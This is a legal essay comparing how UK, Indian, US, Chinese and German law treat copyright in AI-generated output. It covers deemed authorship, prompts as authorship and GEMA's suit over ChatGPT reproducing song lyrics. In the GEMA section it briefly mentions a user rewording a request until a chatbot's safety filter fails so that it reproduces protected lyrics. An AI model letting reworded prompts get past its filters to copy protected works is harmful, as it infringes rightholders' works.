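Parliament dealt with that doubt in the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Part I of the Act, which covers copyright, defines an author as the person who creates the work. For computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, section 9(3) instead treats as the author whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Section 178 defines a work as computer-generated if a computer generates it in circumstances where it has no human author, so authorship under section 9(3) is a legal fiction.

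The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the rule was meant to encourage investment. Lord Young, the minister responsible for the bill, presented it as the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. Ministers were also thinking of weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were valuable but did not clearly qualify for copyright.

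The deemed author gets a shorter copyright and fewer rights than an ordinary author. Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts for 50 years from the end of the year it was made, while ordinary copyright lasts for 70 years from the end of the year the author dies. If an illustrator draws a fox in 2026 and dies in 2076, the drawing stays in copyright until the end of 2146, whereas copyright in a computer-generated picture of a fox made in 2026 would expire at the end of 2076. The deemed author also lacks the main moral rights, which are the rights to be named and to object to derogatory treatment of the work.

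The Act does not explain what counts as an arrangement, but it uses almost the same words to define the producer of a film or sound recording. A film producer can qualify by organising and financing a project without composing any of it. If section 9(3) is read the same way, the owners who lost *Nottage v. Jackson* in 1883 would have had a better argument under it, because they had sent and paid the man who positioned the cricketers.

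### The programmer and the player in Nova v. Mazooma

English judges applied section 9(3) in a dispute over arcade games. Nova Productions made Pocket Money, a game based on pool, and sued Mazooma Games and Bell-Fruit over their pool games. A designer named Jones created images of the table, the balls and the cue for Nova's game. The program combined these images into successive frames, so that the cue appeared to swing round the ball when the player turned a knob.

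In the 2006 judgment, published by The National Archives, Mr Justice Kitchin held that each frame was an artistic work. He did not have to decide whether Jones or the program had created the frames, because Jones was the author either way. If the program had created them, Jones had made the necessary arrangements, because he had devised the look of the game's elements and the rules for generating each frame, and had written the program.

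The player also had some claim to authorship, since the frames depended on where the player aimed and when they pressed the button. Kitchin rejected that claim, writing, "All he has done is to play the game." He found that the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had made none of the arrangements.

The ruling gives little support to any general theory of section 9(3). The defendants did not seriously dispute that the frames were artistic works, and Kitchin assumed for this part of his analysis that Jones had done all the creative work. Nova lost on every claim because its rivals had not copied a substantial part of anything it owned. The Court of Appeal upheld that result in 2007 because, as Pinsent Masons reported, copyright does not protect the general ideas behind a game.

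### Provider, deployer or user

A provider resembles Jones because it builds the software, and it often also runs the computers that produce each picture. But Jones had designed every ball and decided how the program could place it on the screen. The company behind the bicycle shop's image generator did not design the fox or know that anyone would ask for one. If a British court chose the provider as the author anyway, the provider's contract might still pass the copyright to the shop. OpenAI and Anthropic transfer their rights in output, "if any", to the user, and those rights would then include the copyright.

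A deployer's claim depends on how much it decides in advance. Suppose a greeting-card company builds a website on a provider's model, supplies its own characters and layouts, and lets customers pick an animal and an occasion from two menus. The company is in much the same position as Jones, and its customers resemble the pool player. A deployer that gives customers only an empty text box has arranged little beyond access to the model.

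For a general-purpose system, the UK Government thinks the author "will usually be the person who inputted the prompt". That is reasonable because the shop owner's request was the only human step aimed at producing this particular fox. But the government cites no ruling on a generative AI system, and Kitchin's treatment of the player shows that pressing the button that produces a picture is not always enough to make someone its author.

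Oddly, section 9(3) helps only users whose creative contribution was too small to make them authors in the usual way. If the owner had directed the fox picture closely enough to be its human author, it would no longer be computer-generated, and the owner would have the ordinary, longer copyright without needing section 9(3). Kitchin excluded the player partly for lacking artistic skill, which is puzzling because a lack of skill should not count against someone under a rule designed for works without a human author. However, the finding that the player had arranged nothing is enough to support the result.

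### The conflict with originality

A computer-generated work must be original to be protected, even if the law deems someone its author. British courts used to ask whether someone had put enough skill and labour into the work. They now apply a stricter test from EU law.

The Court of Appeal confirmed the change in *THJ Systems Limited v Daniel Sheridan* (2023), a case about software that displayed charts for options traders. According to the copyright scholar Patrick Goold, both the developer, Mr Mitchell, and a user, Daniel Sheridan, claimed the charts under section 9(3). The trial judge had found enough skill and labour in the design of the display, but Lord Justice Arnold ruled that this was the wrong test. The right test, which Wolters Kluwer's *UK Court of Appeal rules on copyright in GUIs* describes as harder to pass, requires an "intellectual creation" of the author's own. The charts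 still passed because Mitchell had made some visual choices in laying them out. The court could therefore treat them as a human author's work without relying on section 9(3).

A picture with no human author does not easily meet this test, because nobody made the creative choices the test requires. The bicycle shop's owner might count as the person who arranged for the picture of the fox to be made, but the owner did not choose the fox's posture or fur.

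Goold argues that this leaves section 9(3) either meaningless or bad law. If a person has to supply the originality, that person is already the author and the section adds nothing. If nobody has to supply it, the section extends copyright to material that would otherwise be free to use, and Goold sees no good reason for that. The UK Government accepts that there appears to be a contradiction. It doubts a court would give the section no effect, since Parliament plainly intended it to have one, but it cannot tell how a court would define an original work that a machine made alone. A court could look for originality in the output rather than in anybody's choices, as India's Registrar of Copyrights has since done. British judges would then apply a different standard of originality to computer-generated works than to other works.

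### The British proposal to remove the protection

In March 2026, after a public consultation, the government proposed to remove the special protection for computer-generated works. It argued that copyright should encourage human creativity, and that the economic case from 1988 no longer holds. Such works were difficult and expensive to produce then, but an AI system can now produce many pictures at very little cost, so people do not need an exclusive right as an incentive. Compilations such as weather data probably now fall under a separate database right. The government also noted that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain does, although neither offers such special protection.

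Among people who answered the relevant questions in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection. That figure may not be representative, because fewer than half of all respondents answered these questions, and many responses to the consultation as a whole drew on campaign template letters. The AI industry's near-silence is more telling, since it had the most obvious reason to defend the rule. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in output. Of the roughly one-third of respondents who answered a question on how removal would affect their own organisation, however, 41% expected a negative effect. The most common worry in the written answers was that removal would cause confusion, and that reform might be better. Some respondents suggested a much shorter right, usually between two and ten years.

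If Parliament repealed section 9(3), a British bicycle shop would have to show that a person had contributed enough creativity to the fox. Works that people make with AI assistance would keep their copyright on that basis. Music and video would lose less protection than text and pictures, because British law separately protects sound recordings and films without requiring human creativity. A shop that generated a jingle could stop a rival from copying the recording, but might not be able to stop it from hiring a singer to perform the same tune.

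The government set no date for any of this. It proposed to keep monitoring how people use the protection and to remove it if no evidence of its value emerges. In *Copyright and AI* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya therefore called removal likely but deferred. Section 9(3) is still in the official text of the Act.

### India's order on A Recent Entrance to Paradise

India adopted a similar rule in 1994 but worded it differently: the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested that wording in 2022, when he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in India, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the author and himself as the owner. He had already failed to register it that way in the United States, and Bomboy (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal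 in March 2026. Singhal recounts in *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* that the Delhi High Court directed the Indian office in April 2026 to decide the application.

The Indian Copyright Office issued its decision on 31 August in *Copyright Office Order* (2026). Thaler said he had designed DABUS and trained it on thesaurus entries, English sentences, photographs he had taken, and short descriptions linking the photographs to the words. The system then varied its internal activity, reinforced some of the resulting patterns and turned one of them into a picture. Thaler gave it no text prompt and did not intervene while it produced the image.

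The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, found the picture original. Indian law requires that a work not be copied and that it show minimal creativity. Pandit looked for that creativity in the picture's arrangement of shapes and colours, which did not reproduce any identified earlier work and was not fixed in advance. The statutory author did not need to have selected each element. This approach avoids the British contradiction, because it assesses the originality of the output and leaves the statute to decide separately who the author is. It also weakens the usual justification for copyright, since the author gets an exclusive right over expression they did not choose.

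DABUS could not be the author because the statute requires a person. Pandit read "person" to mean an entity that the law already recognises as able to own property, make contracts and bear liabilities. Thaler pointed out that a company can be the author of a film in India. Pandit answered that a company is already a legal person before copyright law makes it an author. The same is true of a Hindu idol, which Indian law recognises as a legal person for limited purposes, so a human representative can act for it. Thaler had by then conceded that DABUS could not own or enforce rights. Pandit left the Indian Parliament to decide whether AI systems should ever become authors.

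The harder issue was whether Thaler himself had caused the picture. Thaler argued that he was only a remote cause, since he had created the conditions and DABUS had done the rest. Pandit declined to rank causes by how close they were to the final image. Under the statute, the question is who was responsible for originating the work, and a person who sets up an autonomous process can still be responsible for what it makes. Thaler had built and configured the system, supplied the photographs, curated the language and started the process, and nobody else claimed to have done any of this. Pandit took the idea of an author as the "mastermind" behind a work from *Burrow-Giles*, the case about Sarony's portrait of Wilde, though he did not treat American decisions as binding.

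That comparison is too favorable to Thaler, because Sarony arranged the scene in his photograph, whereas Thaler insisted that he had not determined what his picture looked like. Pandit's order is not quite consistent about how much creative control matters. In one passage, he describes it as a mere aid to finding the person who caused the work. In another, he looks for someone who exercised "such creative control" and made such direct arrangements that the work can fairly be traced to them. Thaler easily qualifies on the looser reading, but on the stricter one it is hard to say what he controlled in this image beyond the material that went into it.

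Thaler still lost, because his application named DABUS as author and himself as owner. In India the author is normally the first owner of copyright, and anyone else needs either a statutory exception or a written assignment signed by the owner or an authorised agent. DABUS could not own or assign a copyright, so Thaler could not acquire one from it, and owning the machine did not give him one. At the hearing in June, the office offered Thaler the chance to name himself as author, but he declined to do so unless the register also recognised DABUS as the generator of the picture. Pandit rejected the application but left Thaler free to seek registration with himself as author.

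### Whether the Indian reasoning covers ordinary users

Pandit confined his ruling to the facts of Thaler's case, which are unusual because Thaler developed the system, supplied the photographs and started the process himself. When the bicycle shop orders its fox, the provider has developed the system, strangers may have supplied most of the pictures, and the owner types a sentence.

The order does little to support a provider's claim to authorship. Pandit wrote that a person does not become the author of every output merely by owning, designing or developing the system, and that an author must have a connection with the particular work. A provider that has never heard of the shop can hardly claim a connection with its fox. The shop owner has one, because the fox would not exist without the owner's request. If causing a work means starting the process that produces it, the shop owner should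 qualify as the author. Pandit also described AI software as an advanced tool whose output is eligible for copyright, which also supports the shop owner's claim.

But he relied on the combination of everything Thaler had done, and a one-line prompt amounts to only a small part of that. If an Indian court required creative control, the owner might not qualify as the author, and there would be no one else to name. The shop would have a stronger case if the owner trained a custom version of the model on photographs of the shop and its lamps and directed the result through many revisions. A firm that did this would be close to Thaler's position and, unlike him, could also point to its prompts.

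### What the deemed author owes

Neither the British nor the Indian rule on computer-generated works puts a duty on the deemed author. Section 9 of the British Act opens with the words "In this Part", which limit its definition of an author to copyright. The person who made the arrangements gets ownership for 50 years, but the section does not require them to check the work or compensate anyone it harms. Britain's Defamation Act 1996 separately defines the author as the originator of the statement, excluding anyone who never intended it to be published. If the bicycle shop were in England, its owner could be the deemed author of the four lines of text under the copyright statute, while the court hearing Hale's claim applied the Defamation Act's definition.

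In India's order, Pandit reserved authorship for persons who can bear liabilities and are responsible for the work's creation. He used these criteria to find someone who could hold and transfer a copyright. An author must therefore be a person whom a court could hold liable, but being an author does not make anyone liable for a particular harm.

The one obligation CONTU mentioned was that the creator of a computer-made work must get permission to use any protected program or data that went into it. This follows from the ordinary rule against using other people's property without consent, and it would bind even someone who did not claim authorship. CONTU also assumed that the person using the computer knew what data the computer was using. The owner of the bicycle shop has no practical way to find out whose images of foxes are in the training data, let alone ask for permission.

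The British consultation treated liability for infringing output separately from authorship. Many respondents thought developers and users should both be liable, with developers bearing more of the burden. The government did not adopt a new rule on this. If it had followed those respondents and kept section 9(3), a British user could have owned the copyright in the fox while the provider bore most of the liability to an illustrator whose drawing the fox copied.

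## Prompts as authorship: Thaler, Allen and Li v. Liu

US law does not deem anyone to have authored a computer-generated work, so an American who wants copyright in AI output has to show that a human authored it. Stephen Thaler asked the American courts to drop that requirement. Jason Allen mainly argues that his prompts satisfied it, and a Chinese court has accepted a similar argument from another user.

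### Thaler's machine as author

In his American application for *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, Thaler named his AI system as the author, as he later did in India. In this application he called the system the Creativity Machine and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". When the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it, he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship and challenged the requirement itself. This let the courts directly address whether a machine can be an author, but it prevented Thaler from arguing that he was the author himself.

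A federal trial court ruled against Thaler in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett inferred its meaning from the rest of the statute. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, which requires the capacity to own property. The copyright's length usually depends on when the author dies. Some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. The Act also mentions authors' nationality and domicile, and joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. Where it mentions machines, it treats them as things people own, repair and use.

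Millett argued that the provisions taken together make sense only if authors are human. She did not treat any of these attributes as essential. An author need not have children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when the law did not let them own the copyright. Her argument is stronger than relying on legal capacity alone, as India's Registrar largely did when he rejected DABUS.

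Her historical argument is somewhat weaker. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and Millett inferred that Congress adopted this meaning in the Act of 1976. She also relied on CONTU's view of the computer as an inert instrument, but CONTU published its final report two years after the Act. The published summaries of its earlier meetings support her argument a little, because no member had suggested there that a computer could be an author.

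Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors of what their employees create, and argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. Millett answered that the Act says an employer is "considered the author", a phrase Congress would not have needed if the employer were simply the author. A human still has to create the work first. Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage creative work. Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people can still obtain copyright in works they make with AI's help.

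The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, or how much a person must contribute to AI output to become its author. It did not consider whether Thaler was the author because he had built and used the system, since he had not raised that argument at the Copyright Office.

Millett wrote that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". She cannot have meant this sentence to settle disagreements about the amount of AI involvement, because she called them "neither here nor there" in Thaler's case. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, reads too much into the sentence when it concludes that the human authorship requirement will have little practical effect because applicants can simply name a person.

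Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether AI output can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*. The Solicitor General, representing the federal government, urged the Court not to take the case. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that outside groups on both sides of the debate wanted the Court to clarify the law. On 2 March 2026, the Court declined without comment to hear the case. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, and appeals courts elsewhere in the country can still disagree with it.

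### The Copyright Office's rule on prompts

Seven weeks before the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addressed how much a person must contribute. The office had received more than 10,000 public comments on AI, about half of which dealt with copyright in output. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that officials should decide each case on its facts.

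Using AI as an aid does not affect copyright, as when a film editor uses it to remove a crowd from a scene or a songwriter asks it for ideas and then writes the song. When the system itself makes expressive choices, the office looks for a human contribution in the prompts, in any of the user's own work that went into the system, and in what the user did with the output.

The office decided that, given the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author. A prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how to express them. To illustrate this, the office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long list of photographic terms. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood listed in the prompt. The system supplied the cat's breed, pose and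 expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. This example used one prompt on one system, so it does not show how much control a skilled user can achieve.

The office did not think that repeatedly revising a prompt changes this. It compared the practice to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. Commenters objected that the painter Jackson Pollock did not decide where every drop landed, and that a wildlife photographer with an automatic camera does not decide when an animal walks past. The office answered that Pollock chose the colours, layers and textures and moved his own body to apply the paint, while the photographer chose the camera's position, angle and exposure. An author can leave some things to chance but must be mainly responsible for how the idea takes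 shape.

Some commenters argued that users become authors by adopting an output as their own. The office rejected this too. It cited the law professor Daniel Gervais, who argued that a shopper who looks for a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, and finds one in a gallery is not its author.

Other specialists think the office went too far. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag had told it that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user an author if the output reflects the user's original conception. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) criticised the office for ruling out any possibility that prompting could involve enough human authorship. The office left open the possibility of changing its position if later systems give users more control.

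Users can claim copyright much more easily when their own work remains visible in the output. If the owner of the bicycle shop drew a fox by hand and asked the tool only to colour it, the owner would keep the copyright in the drawing, including where it remains visible in the finished picture. Whether the owner also had copyright in the colouring would be a separate question.

### Zarya of the Dawn and A Single Piece of American Cheese

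Two registrations show how the office treats the work people do after a system has generated something. Kristina Kashtanova made the images for a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, by giving Midjourney what Kashtanova described as hundreds or thousands of prompts, then registered the book without disclosing Midjourney's role. When the office found out, it replaced the registration in 2023 with a narrower one that covered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of the images and text, but not the individual images. The new registration would stop a rival from reprinting the comic, but not from copying an individual generated picture.

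*A Single Piece of American Cheese* extends that approach to a single picture. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, started with a generated face in the style of stained glass. He then used inpainting, in which the user marks part of an image, has the system generate new versions of only that part, and chooses one. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) counts roughly 35 such edits. Invoke claimed copyright in the selection and arrangement of the pieces but not in any individual piece.

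The office refused the application in August 2024 and then accepted it on 30 January 2025, the day after it released its report. Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, compared the first and final versions and remarked that one might not see much difference. The edits had taken ten minutes, which shows how small the required contribution can be, although it does not count against the registration because American copyright has never depended on the time a work takes.

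The result resembles the copyright in a collage. Copying the whole face would probably infringe, while taking only one of the generated pieces would not. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) calls the distinction between ordinary prompts and inpainting prompts artificial, because the user gives instructions and picks results in both. But Keirsey decided where each new piece went and kept everything around it fixed, which a user who asks for a whole new picture cannot do. It is harder to explain why choosing among pieces counts toward authorship when choosing among complete pictures does not. The office's answer must be that the creativity lies in combining the pieces, which a person who picks one complete picture has not done.

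### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a fine art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He applied to register the copyright that September, listing himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The Copyright Office had seen the news coverage and asked him for the prompts. He refused to disclose them and compared doing so to explaining a magic trick. He described only the kinds of instruction he had given, such as the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and style.

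By his account, Allen entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time. He also used a feature that makes four variations on a chosen image with a similar style and composition. After settling on an image, he enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust details, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

The examiner accepted that Allen had added "new creative authorship" to Midjourney's image and offered to consider registration if he disclaimed the AI-generated material, which he could have done in a brief statement. Allen declined. The people, poses, composition and lighting in the final picture were nearly identical to those in Midjourney's image, so the disclaimer would have given up most of what he wanted to protect. The office refused registration and twice upheld the refusal. Allen sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

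### Control, chance and the camera in Allen's lawsuit

Allen argues that he began with a mental picture and kept revising his prompts until the output matched it. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) recounts that his motion relies on the Supreme Court's low threshold for creativity and on *Burrow-Giles*, where Sarony was held to be the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde although he used a camera and assistants. Allen also says that the Copyright Office is judging an artist's methods instead of the work.

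In its brief of January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that an author may use a machine and need not physically make the work. It objected that most of the creativity in Allen's picture did not come from him, though it said it had never found the picture insufficiently creative. A tone or a style is an idea, and Midjourney determined the particular figures, clothes and lighting that expressed it. The Office compared Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, reviews several attempts and accepts one.

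The office supported this with Midjourney's instructions to users, which recommended short, simple prompts. They warned that the system would randomise anything left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The office also pointed to other people's prompts. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four quite different bunnies, several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. A request for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different pitchers.

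These examples are good evidence about short prompts but weaker evidence about a long prompt that a user has refined for weeks. The office did also cite a more detailed prompt, for an elderly woman on a Star Trek spaceship, and the resulting image got neither the age nor the ship right. Allen cannot easily argue that the examples are unrepresentative, because he withheld the prompts that could have shown it. He has not claimed that he specified the number of people, the dresses or the position of the lights.

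Allen also argues that artists have always benefited from accidents. He cites *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a federal appeals case about engravings of old paintings. The judges suggested that if bad eyesight or a clap of thunder made an engraver depart from the original, the engraver could adopt the change and copyright it. The government answers, on a fair reading of the case, that the slip still came from the engraver's own hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt what Midjourney produced. Allen conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

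The government is less convincing when it treats the prompts as 624 separate attempts. It argues in its brief that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 influenced how Midjourney processed the last. But it also describes the variations feature, which let Allen carry the composition of one image into the next four. That gave him some influence over the direction of the series, even if he could only accept or reject each image as a whole.

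### What the Colorado court can decide

No ruling in *Allen v. Perlmutter* had been reported by early December 2026. The last filing the Artificial Inventor Project lists is Allen's reply of 27 February. Law360 lists William J. Martinez as the judge.

The decision may settle less than either side would like. The judge is reviewing an agency's refusal and can set it aside if it was unreasonable, unsupported by the evidence or contrary to law. The government says that if Allen wins, the court can order the office to reconsider his application but cannot order it to register the picture. Allen could also lose on narrow grounds. He says almost nothing about the disclaimer in his motion, and the judge could uphold the refusal because the picture contains more than a trivial amount of material that he did not author. That would still require a finding about Midjourney's contribution, but not a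 rule that prompts can never create authorship.

The facts are also old for this technology. Allen used Midjourney in 2022, and the government's brief expressly sets aside models from early 2025 onward that let users edit an image by giving instructions in ordinary English. So the court may not consider whether a shop owner can claim authorship by asking for the same fox with the lamp moved to the left.

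### Li v. Liu

In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result from the Copyright Office. Li had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a photorealistic picture of a young woman and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. A blogger named Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that identified Li. The court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

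Li had chosen and arranged words to describe the woman's appearance, her pose and the setting, and had given the software a long list of things to leave out. He had also set the technical parameters and, after seeing the first result, changed some of the words and settings. The court saw aesthetic choice and personal judgment in these steps, although it accepted that Li had not drawn the lines or told the software exactly how to draw each one.

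The judges also ruled out other possible authors. The software could not be the author because Chinese law reserves authorship for people and organisations. Its developers had not intended to make this picture or chosen what it would show, which left Li as the author. The court added that users should tell the public when they have used AI. Li had done so by labelling the picture an AI illustration, and could still be credited as its author.

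### Later Chinese cases on proof

Other Chinese courts have since applied similar reasoning, with varying results. A court in Changshu protected a Midjourney picture of a heart-shaped balloon by a river after its maker, Lin, showed how he had revised the prompts and edited the result in Photoshop. The protection covered only the picture, so it did not stop the defendants from building a real balloon installation based on the same idea.

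In Zhangjiagang, a designer named Feng lost a claim over Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. Feng could not produce the original records of how she had made them, and could not generate the same pictures again. The court was not satisfied that she had made enough creative choices of her own.

The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim over an AI-generated picture of a cat-themed crystal pendant, in a decision it publicised in 2025. The claimant had offered an after-the-fact reconstruction of the process, but the court wanted the original evidence of the creative idea, the instructions, and the choices and changes that led to the picture. This doesn't overrule *Li v. Liu*, but it makes the earlier decision less favourable to claimants than it first appeared. A bicycle shop in Beijing that typed one sentence and kept no records would probably lose its claim to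 the fox.

Allen's application would have had the same problem in these courts. He says he made hundreds of careful choices, but he will not show what they were.

### Why the American and Chinese answers differ

Some of the difference comes from the evidence. Li disclosed the prompts and settings, and Stable Diffusion lets a user fix the random starting point so that the same instructions produce the same picture on the same set-up. Li could then change one instruction at a time and show its effect. This only partly answers the complaint that identical prompts give different results, because a user who can reproduce a picture has not necessarily chosen how it looks.

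The Copyright Office and the Beijing court disagree about whom to credit for a picture's creativity. The originality standard explains little of this disagreement, since the Office accepts that Allen's picture is creative enough. The court treated Li's choices of words and settings as creative choices about the picture, whereas the Office treats comparable choices as ideas until a person also determines how those ideas look in the picture.

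Policy seems to matter more. The Beijing court said that recognising copyright in such pictures would encourage people to create with new tools. That helps explain why it accepted Li's instructions as grounds for authorship of the whole picture, including the details Li had left to the software. Millett, by contrast, left such arguments to Congress, and the Copyright Office advised Congress that no change was needed.

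The two countries' positions also have different legal weight. *Li v. Liu* is a trial court's decision that other Chinese courts need not follow. The American position on prompts comes from an agency, and Allen's case may produce the first court ruling on it.

### Whether users face a stricter test than photographers

A tourist who takes a quick snapshot of a cathedral usually gets a copyright, although the phone's software makes most of the technical decisions. Allen spent far longer on his picture, but in the office's view he has no copyright in most of it. The office is right that effort does not create copyright, but that does not fully explain the different treatment, because the tourist also seems to have made fewer choices than Allen.

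The tourist's few choices, however, take effect directly, as Sarony's did, while a user who asks for a low angle has to wait to see which one appears. This difference justifies refusing copyright only in details that the user did not determine. Courts already make this distinction in photographs. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the copyright in a photograph of a girl riding on her father's shoulders in front of a church did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church. By the same method, a user who described an unusual and detailed layout, and received it, should have some claim to that layout.

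Such a claim would be narrow but useful, because the user could object to an exact copy of the output, though not to another picture of the same subject. A rule that prompts alone never count as authorship therefore holds users to a higher standard than photographers. The rule makes no difference to the bicycle shop owner, who specified no layout.

### Whether a prompt is a commission

The comparison with a commissioned artist has good support in American case law. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what a payroll company's software should do, and an appeals court held that this did not make her an author. A year later, in *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, another court said the same of a builder who had supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

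The Beijing court rejected this comparison. It reasoned that a painter who accepts a commission has a will and puts their own judgment into the work, while an AI model has no will and is not a legal person. The user is therefore the only candidate for authorship and is using the model as a tool.

This does not follow, because the user must have contributed the expression even if there is no other author. Some things have no author. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the court denied copyright in an artist's large wildflower garden, partly because the garden owed its form to nature, even though no other person claimed to have created it.

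But a person who gives instructions can sometimes be the author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had a printing firm combine several maps under his detailed direction. The appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer had only carried out his instructions and had not changed the substance of his expression. These cases depend on how much the person or firm doing the work decides for itself.

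The tool determined nearly everything about the bicycle shop's fox, so the comparison with a commission is a good reason to deny the owner authorship. The comparison is a weaker reason when a user can tell the system to lower the fox's head, move the lamp and leave everything else alone, and the system does exactly that. An owner who made thirty such changes would be closer to the man with the maps, but would still have no claim to the parts of the fox that the tool drew unprompted.

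## Output that copies a protected work: GEMA v. OpenAI and the Ultraman rulings

A user whose prompt contributes too little to make them an author may still have caused the system to copy someone else's work. If a chatbot reproduces the lyrics of a hit song, the provider can blame the user for requesting them, and the user can reply that the provider's system produced them. A Munich court had to decide between these positions in November 2025.

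### Nine songs and a few plain questions

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. They included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), all nine were in the data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. (LG München I is the German name for Munich Regional Court I.)

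GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics by title, or for its chorus and then its verses. For some of the tests, they used custom versions with web search switched off so that the chatbot could not look the words up. The answers mixed real lines with invented ones. For "36 Grad", the chatbot gave the 25-word chorus exactly and then made up a first verse. For "Männer", it got the first four lines right, 15 words in total. The court held that even these short passages were original enough for copyright and remained recognisable among the invented lines.

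OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the answers by repeating its prompts and by telling custom versions of the chatbot that they were experts who knew every lyric. That is a fair criticism of the test, but the instruction contained none of the lyrics, and the lawyers had also used the ordinary version.

### Why a model can contain a copy

OpenAI denied that its models stored the songs, arguing that a model's parameters reflect patterns in the whole body of training text and that nobody can identify a set of parameters that holds "Atemlos". The court did not require anyone to identify such a set. It held that a model has memorised a text from its training data if a simple question brings back that text in recognisable form. The court considered the memorised text a copy, even if it is spread across the parameters, because people can perceive it with technical help. This is nearly the reverse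 of *White-Smith*, in which a piano roll was not a copy because people could not read it.

EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightholder has objected. The court applied that exception to the copies a company makes while assembling training data, but not to the copies that training leaves in the model.

### Why OpenAI, and not the user, made the copy in the answer

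The second copy was the one on the user's screen and in the stored chat history. OpenAI argued that the user alone had made it, because the prompt largely determined the content and started an automatic process.

Under German case law, the maker of a copy is whoever brings it about technically. To distinguish a main wrongdoer from an accomplice, the court used the criminal-law concept of *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. It found that OpenAI had this control because the company had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, and was responsible for the models' design and for the memorisation. The questions had not specified any of the words in the output. In the court's view, merely triggering a copy with a prompt does not make a person its maker.

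German judges treat users of online radio recorders as the makers of the recordings, but the court distinguished those services because a recorder captures whatever broadcast its user picks, whereas OpenAI's models already contained the lyrics. The court also held that OpenAI had committed a separate infringement by making the lyrics available to the public itself, and was not merely hosting other people's material. It added that the company had known about memorisation since at least 2021.

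The court left open an exception under which control might pass to a user who provokes the output, and providers will probably rely on it. It could plausibly apply to someone who pasted in half of "Atemlos" and reworded the request until the safety filter failed.

The court banned OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in these models or in their answers, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered the company to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned, and held it liable for damages, without setting an amount. GEMA lost its claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the ruling is not final.

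On 31 July 2026 the regional court extended its reasoning to music, ruling for GEMA against the song generator Suno (LG München I (2026)). The judgment covers five compositions and the chorus of a sixth. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges found infringement in the training, the model, the offering of the model and the outputs. They compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail when it encodes a work. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

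### Two Ultraman cases, two kinds of liability

Ultraman is a Japanese television superhero owned by Tsuburaya Productions. The company's Chinese licensee sued two AI platforms over pictures of him and won against both on different grounds.

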